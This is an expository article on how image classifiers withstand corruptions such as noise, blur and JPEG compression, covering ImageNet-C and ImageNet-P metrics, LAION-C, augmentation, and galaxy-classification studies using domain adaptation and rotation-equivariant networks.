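Researchers measure the effect of ordinary corruptions by applying them to labelled images and counting the wrong predictions. Most use ImageNet-C or a variant of it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C along with ImageNet-P, which counts how often a classifier's prediction changes between slightly perturbed versions of the same image.

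The paper defines *corruption robustness* as a classifier's average accuracy over a set of corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in practice. This measure is more useful to someone who runs a scientific archive than accuracy under worst-case perturbations, if the test corruptions resemble those in the archive.

### From five distortions to fifteen

An earlier study, *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016), found that some corruptions do far more harm than others. It tested four convolutional networks on ten photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes after adding blur or noise, reducing the contrast, or compressing the images with JPEG or JPEG 2000.

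Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. In one example, a slight blur changed the prediction for a Persian cat to "toy poodle". With noise of standard deviation 90, average accuracy fell below 20 per cent, although people could still recognise the objects easily. Compression had much less effect. Accuracy hardly changed between JPEG qualities of 100 and 20, and began to drop only below about 10.

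Dodge and Karam also examined the layer outputs of one of the networks, VGG-16. Blur changed the output of the first layer only slightly but changed that of the last convolutional layer a great deal. Noise had a visible effect from the first layer on, because many of the early filters respond to fine detail.

ImageNet-C extends this approach to 15 corruptions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich applied to ImageNet's validation images:

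- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (the photon noise of a dim exposure) and impulse noise, which gives scattered pixels extreme values, as bit errors can.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: low contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so there are 75 corrupted versions of every image. Networks must be trained without these corruptions, because the benchmark tests performance on unfamiliar distortions. Researchers may train on other data and other distortions, and they can use four extra corruptions to tune a method before the final test. The corrupted images are saved as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a test on Gaussian noise also includes a little compression error.

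Severity has no common unit across corruptions, so step 3 of fog and step 3 of JPEG are only the third of five settings that the designers chose for each. A tester can't easily use a standard measure of image quality instead. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (2025) argues from theory and experiment that, under general conditions, these measures, which follow human judgement, are independent of a network's performance. It also builds a measure around the classification task and reports that this measure predicts performance well.

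### Corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others for every network, so a plain average of error rates would depend mostly on the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of a fixed reference, AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let *E*₁ to *E*₅ be the network's error rates at the five severities of one corruption, and *R*₁ to *R*₅ those of AlexNet. The *corruption error* is

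CE = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + *R*₃ + *R*₄ + *R*₅)

The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100 per cent by definition, and lower is better.

Suppose a network's error rates under some blur are 20, 25, 30, 40 and 55 per cent, and the reference's are 40, 50, 60, 75 and 90. The sums are 170 and 315, so the corruption error is 170/315, or 54 per cent, which means the network makes about half as many errors as the reference.

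Part of that advantage has nothing to do with blur, because the network may also make fewer errors on clean images. The *relative corruption error* subtracts the clean error rates, *E*₀ and *R*₀, at every severity:

Relative CE = [(*E*₁ − *E*₀) + … + (*E*₅ − *E*₀)] / [(*R*₁ − *R*₀) + … + (*R*₅ − *R*₀)]

If the clean error rates in the example are 15 per cent for the network and 35 per cent for the reference, the numerator is 170 − 75 = 95 and the denominator is 315 − 175 = 140, which gives a relative score of 68 per cent. The blur raises the network's error rate by about two-thirds as many percentage points as it raises the reference's, so the network's lead is smaller than under the first score.

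Neither score gives the error rate that a user of the network will experience. That rate is the corruption error multiplied by AlexNet's average error for that corruption. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, which has a clean error rate of 23.9 per cent, compared with 43.5 per cent for AlexNet.

| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's average error (approx.) | ResNet-50's relative CE |
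|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80% | 71% | 104% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75% | 61% | 97% |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89% | 73% | 126% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 32% | 62% |
| JPEG | 60.7% | 77% | 47% | 132% |

The corruption errors for noise and JPEG are almost the same, but ResNet-50 misclassifies 71 per cent of the noisy images and only 47 per cent of the compressed ones. JPEG still has the worst relative score in the table. Compression raises AlexNet's error rate by 17 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 23, although ResNet-50 makes fewer errors on clean images.

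These JPEG losses look much larger than those Dodge and Karam found. The networks differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the compression settings. If accuracy holds up down to a quality of about 20, an average loss of 23 points implies that most of ImageNet-C's JPEG steps compress images far more than an ordinary archive does.

The mean is also less useful for scientific work because it weights all fifteen corruptions equally, however often each occurs. It includes results that are irrelevant to some users, such as the score on snow for a telescope archive or on fog for a hospital. Someone choosing a network for either would do better to use the individual results for noise, blur and compression instead of the mean.

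### Results from 2019

The published scores cover networks from 2012 to about 2018 and are now mainly of historical interest. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7 per cent and a mean relative score of 105.0, where AlexNet scores 100 on both. Corruption raised AlexNet's average error rate from 43.5 to about 79 per cent and ResNet-50's from 23.9 to about 61, increases of roughly 35 to 37 percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better network designs had improved general accuracy but barely improved robustness to corruption.

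Even among networks trained on the same photographs, clean accuracy was an imperfect guide to robustness. DenseNet-121 had a higher error rate than ResNet-50 on clean images, at 25.6 per cent, but a lower mean corruption error, at 73.4 per cent. ResNeXt-101, the largest network in the comparison, had a mean corruption error of 62.2 per cent and a relative score of 80.1.

Later networks score much higher than ResNet-50, which classified about 39 per cent of ImageNet-C images correctly. A comparison published in 2025 included 40 networks that each classified at least 60 per cent correctly.

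### Flips that accuracy does not show

None of these scores measures how many predictions flip between right and wrong, and flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the accuracy. Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 galaxy images and gets 900 right. After compression, it gets 40 of those 900 wrong and 40 of the other 100 right. Accuracy is still 90 per cent, but 80 predictions, or 8 per cent, have flipped.

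This doesn't matter to an astronomer who needs only a catalogue's overall accuracy, but it changes the list for one who picks individual galaxies for further observation. Two teams working from differently compressed copies of the same archive would disagree about 80 objects.

ImageNet-P measures this kind of instability. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames that differ slightly from one to the next. The subject may slide across the picture one pixel at a time, or the brightness may drift. For *m* sequences of *n* frames each, the *flip probability* is the share of neighbouring frames with different predictions:

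FP = (number of changes in the predicted class) / [*m*(*n* − 1)]

Frames with random noise have no natural order, so the test compares the prediction for each one with the prediction for the clean original. A network's *flip rate* is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's for the same perturbation, and the *mean flip rate* is the average over ten perturbations. If a network's prediction changes in 6 per cent of comparisons and AlexNet's changes in 10 per cent, the network's flip rate is 60 per cent.

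In 2019, networks were unstable under changes that most people would barely notice. When the subject grew or shrank slightly between frames, the prediction of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed 15.6 per cent of the time. ResNet-50 had a mean flip rate of 58.0 per cent, which is a relative score. In absolute terms, its prediction changed on about 14 per cent of frames with faint Gaussian noise and 3 per cent of small steps in brightness.

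Networks can rank differently on stability than on accuracy under corruption. VGG-19 had a worse mean corruption error than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7 per cent) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8).

To count flips, a tester classifies the original and the compressed copy of each image and compares the two answers. This requires no labels, so it is practical for archives where the true classes are unknown. But a low flip rate doesn't prove that a classifier is accurate, since one that labels every galaxy a spiral never flips. The measure is most useful alongside an error rate from a labelled sample.

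### Choosing the best compression for each image

Some flips correct a mistake. In *Compression Helps Deep Learning in Image Classification*, Yang, Amer and Jiang (2021) asked how much a classifier could gain from such flips. They made ten JPEG copies of every ImageNet validation image, at qualities from 100 down to 10 in steps of 10, which gave 11 versions including the original. A program then picked the version for which the network ranked the true class highest, choosing the lowest quality if several tied.

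Accuracy rose from 77.6 to 83.4 per cent for the network Inception V3 and from 75.6 to 81.0 per cent for a version of ResNet-50. The chosen files were also about an eighth the size of the originals. In one case, the network classified the original photograph of a brambling as a junco, another small bird, and gave "brambling" a probability of 37 per cent. At quality 10, that probability rose to 72 per cent.

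The program could pick the best version of each image only because it knew the true class, which a working classifier does not. The 83.4 per cent is the share of images that Inception V3 gets right in at least one of 11 attempts. For 5.8 per cent of the images, it got the original wrong and some compressed copy right, so corrective flips are fairly common. The figure does not measure how many images went from right to wrong in some copy. Picking the best version makes compression look helpful, whereas a program that used the label to pick the worst version, similar to the worst-case searches that attackers use, would make it look harmful.

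Yang and colleagues suggest that compression helps by removing distracting background detail, and they show that, for two photographs, the network's early layers give a cleaner outline of the animal after compression. That may be true of some images. But 11 attempts at an image near the boundary between two classes would often include a correct one even if compression only changed the scores slightly and at random. Testing ten copies with slight noise instead of compression error would help separate the two explanations.

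Two other results from the same study are closer to what a pipeline could achieve. When every image was compressed at the same quality setting, overall accuracy fell as the quality fell. Feeding all 11 versions of each image into a network that combined them without using the true class raised accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points and required roughly 11 times the computation in most of the network.

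Another selector from the study may be more useful for storage. For each image, it picks the lowest quality at which the predicted class is the same as for the original. It needs no labels, and it shrank the files by a factor of 8.8 for both networks. Predictions are guaranteed to stay the same only for the network used to select the files, so a team that later switches to another classifier would have to test them again.

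### When blur and compression are no longer new

ImageNet-C was meant to test networks on corruptions they had not been trained on. This worked while most networks were trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many newer ones are trained on web collections such as LAION, which contains hundreds of millions to billions of captioned images, and the web is full of blurred and heavily compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar-looking images. A comparison of embeddings also showed that ImageNet-C was closer to LAION than their own new test images were.

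A high score on ImageNet-C can therefore mean that a network classifies unfamiliar images well, or only that its training data included many similar ones. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues designed six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. They applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, producing 131,040 images. The photographs fall into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing would give about 6 per cent accuracy.

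Nineteen people took a version of the test in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two more seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Together they completed 11,400 trials. The table gives average accuracy over the five strengths. The "best network" and "best person" can differ from row to row.

| Distortion | What it does to the image | Best network | Best person | Average person |
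|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short vertical strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Covers it with 100 to 1,200 scraps of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
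| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |

The best single network, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5 per cent over the six distortions, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone scored 19.9 per cent. The best human results averaged 55.2 per cent and typical human results 47.0 per cent. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten networks on distorted images.

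The networks' lead comes mostly from the last three distortions. At the highest strength, the stickers hide about 92 per cent of the object, and Li and colleagues think that networks rely on whatever background still shows. Networks and people also tended to fail on different images, so human performance is a poor guide to which images a network will misclassify. A network can evidently be more robust than a person by this measure without processing images in a similar way.

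LAION-C also reveals differences between networks that are about equally accurate on clean photographs. Two vision transformers with clean accuracies of 85.4 and 85.5 per cent scored 36.4 and 47.1 per cent respectively on LAION-C. The lower-scoring model was trained on LAION's billions of images and the other on a smaller curated set, but they also divide images into patches of different sizes, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference affected the scores.

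A network that has learned to ignore JPEG errors makes more reliable predictions on a scientific archive's JPEG files, even if it learned to do so from compressed training images. But the same robustness score could mislead readers about how the network handles a corruption absent from its training data, such as a failing row of detector pixels.

### A plant-disease classifier that tolerates compression but not noise

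A small network shows how uneven one classifier's robustness can be. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained it to recognise healthy and diseased radish, potato and pointed gourd plants in 12 classes. They photographed the plants with two smartphones under controlled lighting and saved the pictures as JPEGs. The network correctly classified 99.57 per cent of 1,870 clean test images. They then applied five corruptions at five severities without retraining it.

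| Corruption | Accuracy at severity 5 | Average over severities 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 67.81% | 91.85% |
| Gaussian blur | 64.06% | 90.40% |
| Lower brightness | 23.21% | 65.88% |
| Noise | 20.16% | 63.37% |
| Higher brightness | 23.85% | 56.40% |

Under compression, accuracy stayed above 95 per cent up to severity 4, then dropped to 67.81 per cent at severity 5. That last step accounts for about four-fifths of the average loss; over the first four, compression lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. With noise, accuracy was 97.11 per cent at severity 2, 67.33 at severity 3 and 20.16 at severity 5. In both cases, an average over the five steps would hide where the sharp drop begins, which is what a user most needs to know.

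Mandal and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data, which were JPEG files without strong noise or large changes in exposure. This fits the brightness results well but is less convincing for compression, because the network tolerated blur almost as well as JPEG even though the researchers had removed blurred photographs from the collection. Shrinking each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels would also have averaged away much of the original compression error, so little of it may have remained in the training images. Their other explanation, that mild blur and compression leave the colour and texture of the diseased patches intact, fits both the blur and compression results. Retraining the network on uncompressed photographs would show how much the file format matters.

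### Training on corrupted images

The most common remedy is *augmentation*, altering the training images at random while keeping their labels. On each pass through the training set, a program might blur one image, add noise to another and darken a third. Training then adjusts the weights so that the right class still gets the highest score on the altered copies. This makes the network less sensitive to the particular patterns of pixel change that the program produces.

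Training on distorted images works very well when the training and test corruptions match. To check that LAION-C's images were still recognisable in principle, Li and colleagues retrained a large vision transformer on other photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent on vertical lines (from 19.4 to 90.0 per cent on the strongest) and from 24.6 to 67.4 per cent on stickers. On clean images, it fell only from 99.8 to 99.2 per cent.

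Improving a classifier on one corruption often does not improve it on others. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite experiments in which training a network on one type of blur did not help it with other types, and training on several types slightly lowered its performance. They tried a related method themselves, rewarding a ResNet-50 for giving the same answer with and without uniform noise. The mean corruption error rose at every setting, and the network did no better even on other kinds of noise.

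Training on less specific alterations has worked better. One method repaints training photographs in the styles of various artworks. This scrambles their texture but keeps the shapes, so the network has to rely less on texture. Adding the repainted pictures to the normal training photographs reduced ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3 per cent, although none of the repainted pictures contained ImageNet-C's noise, blur or fog.

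Researchers have since proposed many such schemes, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) combined repainted pictures with computer-generated ones. They reached 93.54 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same types of corruption to CIFAR-10's small images. The combination worked well with one popular set of random alterations but not with some others, so adding more augmentation doesn't always help.

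It is unclear how much of this progress would extend to corruptions outside the standard list. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie created ten new corruptions for ImageNet, including checkerboards, sparkles and the rippling distortion of light seen through water. According to Li and colleagues, the work showed that some augmentations scored well on ImageNet-C only because they resembled its corruptions.

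An average score can also hide worse performance on some corruptions. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) trains classifiers on images that a second network has altered to make them hard to classify. With one choice of second network, the error on ImageNet-C's digital corruptions fell from 62.2 to 56.1 per cent, but the error on noise rose from 76.0 to 85.3 per cent, and clean accuracy fell from 74.9 to 70.6 per cent. That trade-off might suit a user with compressed images, but a user with short, noisy exposures would be worse off.

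Researchers can test whether robustness carries over to new corruptions by keeping some corruptions out of training. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), a study of classifiers that look for irregularities in images, trained one version of its classifier on a full set of augmentations, including the changes of brightness and framing used in later tests, and a second version without those changes. The first version did better on clean images, but the researchers based their conclusions about robustness on the second, because the first might have done well only by having trained on the changes being tested.

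Unlike a benchmark, a pipeline doesn't always need training on one corruption to help with others. If an archive compresses every file at one known quality, its classifier should be trained on files compressed the same way, whether or not that also helps with fog. The wider benefit matters for corruptions nobody planned for, and a team can estimate it by leaving one realistic corruption out of training and then testing on it.

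Accuracy on clean test images cannot show whether augmentation is worthwhile. When Mandal and colleagues removed AgroVisNet's augmentation (small rotations, shifts, zooms and contrast changes), clean accuracy rose from 99.04 to 99.20 per cent, a difference of three images out of 1,870. They still kept the augmentation, because photographs from real fields will vary more than their own.

Cleaning the images before classification is an alternative, but it can increase errors. When Hendrycks and Dietterich used a denoising program that estimates the noise in each image and removes a matching amount, ResNet-50's mean corruption error rose from 76.7 to 82.1 per cent, probably because the program also smoothed fine detail out of images that contained no noise. Evening out local contrast worked better. After brief retraining on images processed this way, the network's mean corruption error was 74.5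 per cent, and its accuracy on clean images improved slightly.

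## Galaxy shapes under telescope noise and single-pixel errors

Augmentation works best when a team can imitate a corruption on images it has already labelled. A new sky survey may differ from an old one in ways that are hard to imitate, and its images start out unlabelled. *Domain adaptation* methods are meant for such cases. They train a network to classify using labelled images of one kind, while also pushing it to represent images of another kind, often unlabelled, in the same way.

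In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović and colleagues tested this remedy on simulated galaxy images altered by either the extra noise of a short exposure or the worst-case change to a single pixel. They concluded that the remedy makes networks more robust to both. Their evidence is much stronger for noise than for single pixels, and later tests on real images have had mixed results.

### Galaxies after one and ten years of exposure

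The galaxies come from IllustrisTNG100, a simulation of how gas, stars, dark matter and black holes form galaxies. A formula sorted them into spirals, ellipticals and mergers by how unevenly each galaxy's light is spread across the pixels and how far the brightest fifth of that light extends. The classes meet along straight lines in a plot of these two measurements, so galaxies on either side of a line can look almost the same but have different labels.

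Each galaxy has two images. One simulates the total exposure that Rubin's survey would collect in ten years, which is 5,520 seconds in each of two filters and 2,400 seconds in a third. The other has a tenth of that exposure, so its signal-to-noise ratio is about 3.2 times lower. Both include blur from the atmosphere and the telescope. Ćiprijanović and colleagues simulated each image as one long exposure, whereas the real survey combines many 30-second exposures. The simulated images therefore lack the readout noise and resampling of real ones.

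The sample has 14,312 spirals, 8,151 ellipticals and only 2,542 mergers. To balance the classes, the team added flipped and rotated copies of the mergers, bringing their number to 12,710, and then randomly divided all the images into training, validation and test sets. Because the training set received 70 per cent of the images, it contains at least one other version of about 99 per cent of the merger images in the test set. The reported accuracies are therefore probably somewhat higher than the networks would reach on new galaxies.

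The team trained two networks on the ten-year images. ResNet18 has about 11.2 million adjustable weights, and ConvNet, the three-layer network described earlier, has about 1.2 million. The team then tested each network on both kinds of image.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on ten-year images | Accuracy on one-year images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 72% | 43% |
| ResNet18 | With domain adaptation | 82% | 66% |
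| ConvNet | Ordinary | 70% | 48% |
| ConvNet | With domain adaptation | 69% | 57% |

An accuracy of 43 per cent is close to useless here, because a program that called every galaxy a spiral would score about 41 per cent. In a random sample of 250 galaxies, the ordinary ResNet18 classified 88 per cent of the one-year images as mergers. (The paper counts all of these as mistakes, but that is hard to reconcile with 43 per cent accuracy, so the figure probably includes some real mergers.)

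### How maximum mean discrepancy works

The adaptation method in *DeepAdversaries* is *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which measures how far apart two sets of embeddings are. It starts from the similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b*:

*k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖*a* − *b*‖ is the straight-line distance between them and σ is a width that the researchers choose. The similarity is 1 for identical embeddings, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at a distance of 3σ. The MMD loss combines three averages of this similarity:

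*L*(MMD) = (average *k* between two ten-year images) + (average *k* between two one-year images) − 2 × (average *k* between a ten-year and a one-year image)

Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 within each set and 0.1 between the sets. The loss is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.0. If training raises the similarity between the sets to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.2. When the two sets have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the loss is zero.

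A single width can fail when the two sets are far apart. If they lie 10σ apart, the similarity between them is practically zero and stays there when they move slightly closer, so the loss has practically no gradient to train on. Ćiprijanović and colleagues therefore combined similarities computed with several widths.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

*L* = *L*(classification) + λ*L*(MMD)

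The classification loss is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. It requires labels, so the program computes it from the ten-year images alone. The MMD loss requires only embeddings, so the one-year images can be unlabelled. Both losses depend on the same weights, and each training step adjusts those weights to lower the sum. The last layer learns the boundaries between classes from the labelled images. If the embeddings of the noisy one-year images fall in the same regions, those boundaries work for them too.

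The constant λ sets the balance, and the team chose 0.05 after trying various values. If λ is too large, training can fail completely, because a network that gives every image the same embedding has an MMD loss of zero but cannot separate the classes.

MMD also does not take class into account, so it can be low even if the network has embedded the noisy spirals in the same place as the clean ellipticals. The team advise against using it for very complex problems. It works best when both sets contain the classes in the same proportions, as they do here because both contain the same galaxies. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of the galaxies in a labelled survey are spirals but only 30 per cent in a new one. If the embeddings match perfectly and the network classifies the first survey without error, it will call 60 per cent of the new galaxies spirals, and at least half of those labels will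 be wrong.

Kharuk (2026), in *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, demonstrated this problem on a toy simulation of nine detectors that record particle showers from cosmic rays. One network was trained to estimate each shower's energy. A second was trained to identify from the first network's embeddings whether the shower came from the "simulated" or the "experimental" set, while the first was also trained to make that impossible. This method, called adversarial domain adaptation, worked well when both sets had the same mix of energies, but when the mixes differed, it pulled the estimates towards the simulated mix. Kharuk corrects this by weighting the simulated showers during training so that their mix matches the network's current estimate of the experimental mix. Without such a correction, an astronomer who uses an adapted network to measure the share of mergers in a new survey may get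 a result biased towards the share in the training set.

### The gain under noise

Adaptation raised accuracy on the one-year images by 23 percentage points for ResNet18 and 9 for ConvNet. The test set has about 7,000 images, so sampling error is only about half a point. Ćiprijanović and colleagues trained each version once, and a different random seed would probably give slightly different figures. But a 23-point difference is very unlikely to come from the seed alone.

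MMD's share of the gain is harder to determine. The ordinary training penalised large weights ten times as strongly as the adapted training did (0.001 against 0.0001), so the two versions differ in more than the added loss. This matters most for ResNet18's 10-point gain on the ten-year images. The team attributes that gain to the MMD loss stopping the network from memorising its training images, which let it train for longer. This is plausible, since the smaller ConvNet had no such gain, but a comparison with equal penalties would be more convincing.

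The researchers also did not compare domain adaptation with augmentation. They knew the correct class of every one-year image and could have trained on those labels, or added random noise to the ten-year images. Either method might have matched or beaten 66 per cent. Domain adaptation is most useful when neither is possible, for instance when the new images are sharper or deeper than the labelled ones. In *Robustness of deep learning algorithms in astronomy* (Ćiprijanović, Perdue and colleagues, 2021), the workshop version of the study, the team point out that a real survey would produce its one-year images first and that adaptation should also work from one-year to ten-year images, but they tested only the reverse.

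### Distance to a flipped image

For the one-pixel test, Ćiprijanović and colleagues drew 150 test images at random and ran a differential evolution search of at most 80 rounds on each. The search flipped the classification of 136 images both with and without adaptation on ResNet18, and of 134 on ConvNet. At least 90 per cent of the images therefore flipped on the adapted ResNet18, so adaptation lowered its flip rate by at most about 9 percentage points.

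In a typical example, the ordinary ResNet18 classified a spiral galaxy correctly from its ten-year image, but labelled it a merger from its one-year image and an elliptical when one pixel was altered. The adapted network classified the one-year image correctly, but still labelled the galaxy an elliptical after a one-pixel change.

The claim that adaptation protects against single-pixel errors depends mainly on distances between embeddings. For each flipped image, the team measured how far the embedding moved when the pixel changed. They reasoned that an accidental change is less likely to push an image into the wrong class if its embedding has to move further to get there. The table gives the mean distances, along with those between the ten-year and one-year images of the same galaxies.

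| Network | Training | Distance to one-year image | Distance to flipped one-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 20.2 | 16.8 |
| ResNet18 | With domain adaptation | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| ConvNet | Ordinary | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| ConvNet | With domain adaptation | 8.3 | 4.1 |

The distance to the flipped image grew by a factor of about 2.3 for ResNet18 and 1.3 for ConvNet, but distances in two separately trained networks have no common scale. Doubling every number in a network's embeddings and halving the weights of its last layer would double every distance without changing any score or prediction. The team warns against comparing ResNet18's distances with ConvNet's for a similar reason, and the objection also applies to two trainings of one network. The ordinary training also penalized large weights more strongly, which may have kept its embeddings closer together and produced part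 of the difference.

If changing one pixel moves an embedding by 38 units rather than 17, the network may have become more sensitive to that pixel, not more robust. To tell which, we would need to know how far the original image is from the class boundary on the same scale, or how often an arbitrary pixel change flips the prediction. The team does report that the search needed more rounds to flip the adapted networks' predictions, which is better evidence of robustness, but gives no average number of rounds.

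The standard errors, 0.4 for the distance of 16.8 and 1.3 for 38.1, reflect only the variation between images within one trained network. Training the network again could shift all the distances.

The team did not compress images or place faults at random, so even a clear result would apply only to worst-case pixels. In the workshop version, the team argues that software that compresses and decompresses large amounts of data could accidentally change one pixel. However, JPEG errors spread over whole blocks of pixels.

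Random pixel faults may well be mild. *Machine Learning in Space* (2024) tested three networks for use on spacecraft with simulated camera faults of increasing strength. Dark current and streaks lowered performance the most, while hot pixels had a relatively small effect, which the paper contrasts with the damage from one-pixel attacks. The networks were U-Nets, which usually label every pixel separately, so a local fault may affect them less than it would affect a network that gives a whole galaxy one label.

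### Networks that treat rotated galaxies alike

A galaxy has no natural "up", so its class shouldn't depend on how the camera was turned. An ordinary convolutional network has to learn this from examples, but researchers can build it into the network's design instead.

A function *f* is *equivariant* to a transformation *T* if transforming the input has a predictable effect on the output: *f*(*Tx*) = *T*′*f*(*x*), where *T*′ is the matching transformation of the output. It is *invariant* if the output does not change, so *f*(*Tx*) = *f*(*x*). Ordinary convolution is equivariant to shifts because it slides the same grid of weights over the whole image, so when a spiral arm moves ten pixels to the right, the response to it does too. But an arm rotated by 90 degrees may match a different grid of weights or none.

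An equivariant network applies each grid of weights in several orientations. With four quarter-turns, each grid produces four maps of sums. When the galaxy turns by 90 degrees, the maps turn with it and swap places. Later layers preserve the orientation information, and a final step combines the maps into numbers that do not depend on the galaxy's orientation. Researchers call the set of *N* equally spaced rotations C*ₙ* and the set that also includes mirror images D*ₙ*. D4 consists of four rotations and four reflections. Quarter-turns map a square grid of pixels exactly onto itself, but smaller turns require interpolation, so the network is only approximately equivariant to them.

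In *E(2) Equivariant Neural Networks for Robust Galaxy Morphology Classification*, Pandya, Patel and colleagues (2023) compared equivariant networks with an ordinary convolutional network of the same layout on real photographs. Their dataset, Galaxy10 DECaLS, has 17,736 colour images in ten classes, which volunteers labelled over several rounds of voting. They set aside 3,542 images for testing. All the networks trained on randomly rotated images, so the ordinary network could also learn that orientation is irrelevant.

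| Added noise, relative to the image's signal | Ordinary network | D16 network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.84% | 95.22% |
| 25% | 81.93% | 95.00% |
| 50% | 66.43% | 89.67% |

The ordinary network lost 18 percentage points of accuracy at 50 per cent noise, while the D16 network lost fewer than six. At 75 per cent noise, the best equivariant network was the simpler D4, with an accuracy of 65.47 per cent. The ordinary network scored 16.12 per cent, not far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. The D16 network's accuracy on clean images is 95.52 per cent in the paper's abstract and 95.22 per cent in its main text. One is presumably a misprint, but the difference is too small to affect any comparison.

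Sharing weights between orientations prevents the network from learning a pattern that works in only one of them, so it has fewer accidental patterns to depend on. This may be why noise does less damage. Too much symmetry may also be a disadvantage, since noise is not symmetrical. Pandya and colleagues suggest this is why more orientations stopped helping at the highest noise level. The larger equivariant networks took up to five hours to train, compared with about two for the ordinary one.

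The one-pixel search changed the ordinary network's classification of 3.60 per cent of the test images. The lowest rate was 1.75 per cent, for D2, which has two rotations and two reflections. C1, which uses the equivariant software but has no symmetry beyond shifts, had the same rate as the ordinary network, so the symmetry probably accounts for the improvement. The rate did not keep falling with more symmetry, and was 3.15 per cent for C16. The team lacked the computing power to run the search on D16.

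Images did not consistently have to travel further in more robust networks before their classification flipped. The mean distance to a flipped image was shorter for D2, the most robust network, than for the ordinary one. For C16, which was only slightly more robust than the ordinary network, it was about twice as long.

### Why the flip rates differ so much

One-pixel changes altered the predicted class of at least 89 per cent of the images in *DeepAdversaries*, but under 4 per cent in Pandya and colleagues' study of Galaxy10 DECaLS. A weaker search probably doesn't explain the low figure, because Pandya and colleagues used 400 guesses over as many as 200 rounds, while the earlier study had a limit of 80 rounds. The studies differ in several other ways, and neither tested which difference matters most.

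Small margins are a likely cause. ResNet18 with ordinary training misclassified 28 per cent of the simulated ten-year images, and it probably got many of the rest right by only a small margin, because the formula sets a sharp cutoff in a continuous range of galaxies. The random sample of 150 may also include images that the network misclassified before any pixel changed. The volunteers' labels went through strict filtering, which tends to remove ambiguous galaxies, and the networks trained on them were more accurate.

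The networks' design may also matter. After its first layers, ConvNet keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two neighbourhood, so a single bright spike survives. Pandya and colleagues' networks average neighbouring values instead, so a spike among three zeros shrinks to a quarter of its value at each such step. Each pixel is also a smaller part of a Galaxy10 DECaLS image (256 by 256 pixels as published) than of a *DeepAdversaries* image (100 by 100). *DeepAdversaries* states a limit on the number of altered pixels but none on their brightness. If its search could go beyond the normal range of values, flips would have been easier to find.

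The low figure is reassuring for an observatory because random single-pixel faults would flip fewer than 4 per cent of the ordinary network's predictions on images like these, and probably far fewer, unless the search missed many harmful changes. Running the same search on both sets of images with the same network would show whether the high rate comes from the simulated galaxies or from the networks.

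### Domain adaptation on real surveys

Adaptation has since improved galaxy classification on real images, though by less than in *DeepAdversaries*. *SIDDA* (Pandya, Patel and colleagues, 2025) replaced MMD with the Sinkhorn divergence, which is based on the smallest total movement needed to turn one set of embeddings into the other. It also adjusts the balance between the two losses during training, so researchers don't have to find a good λ by trial and error.

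The labelled images came from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS) and the unlabelled ones from the newer DESI Legacy Imaging Surveys, which include fainter and more distant galaxies and have different noise and blur. Each set contained 40,000 galaxies in six classes, and every network was trained three times.

| Network | SDSS accuracy, no adaptation | DESI accuracy, no adaptation | DESI accuracy, with adaptation |
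|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.5% | 70.7% | 77.5% |
| D4 equivariant | 86.7% | 79.5% | 83.1% |

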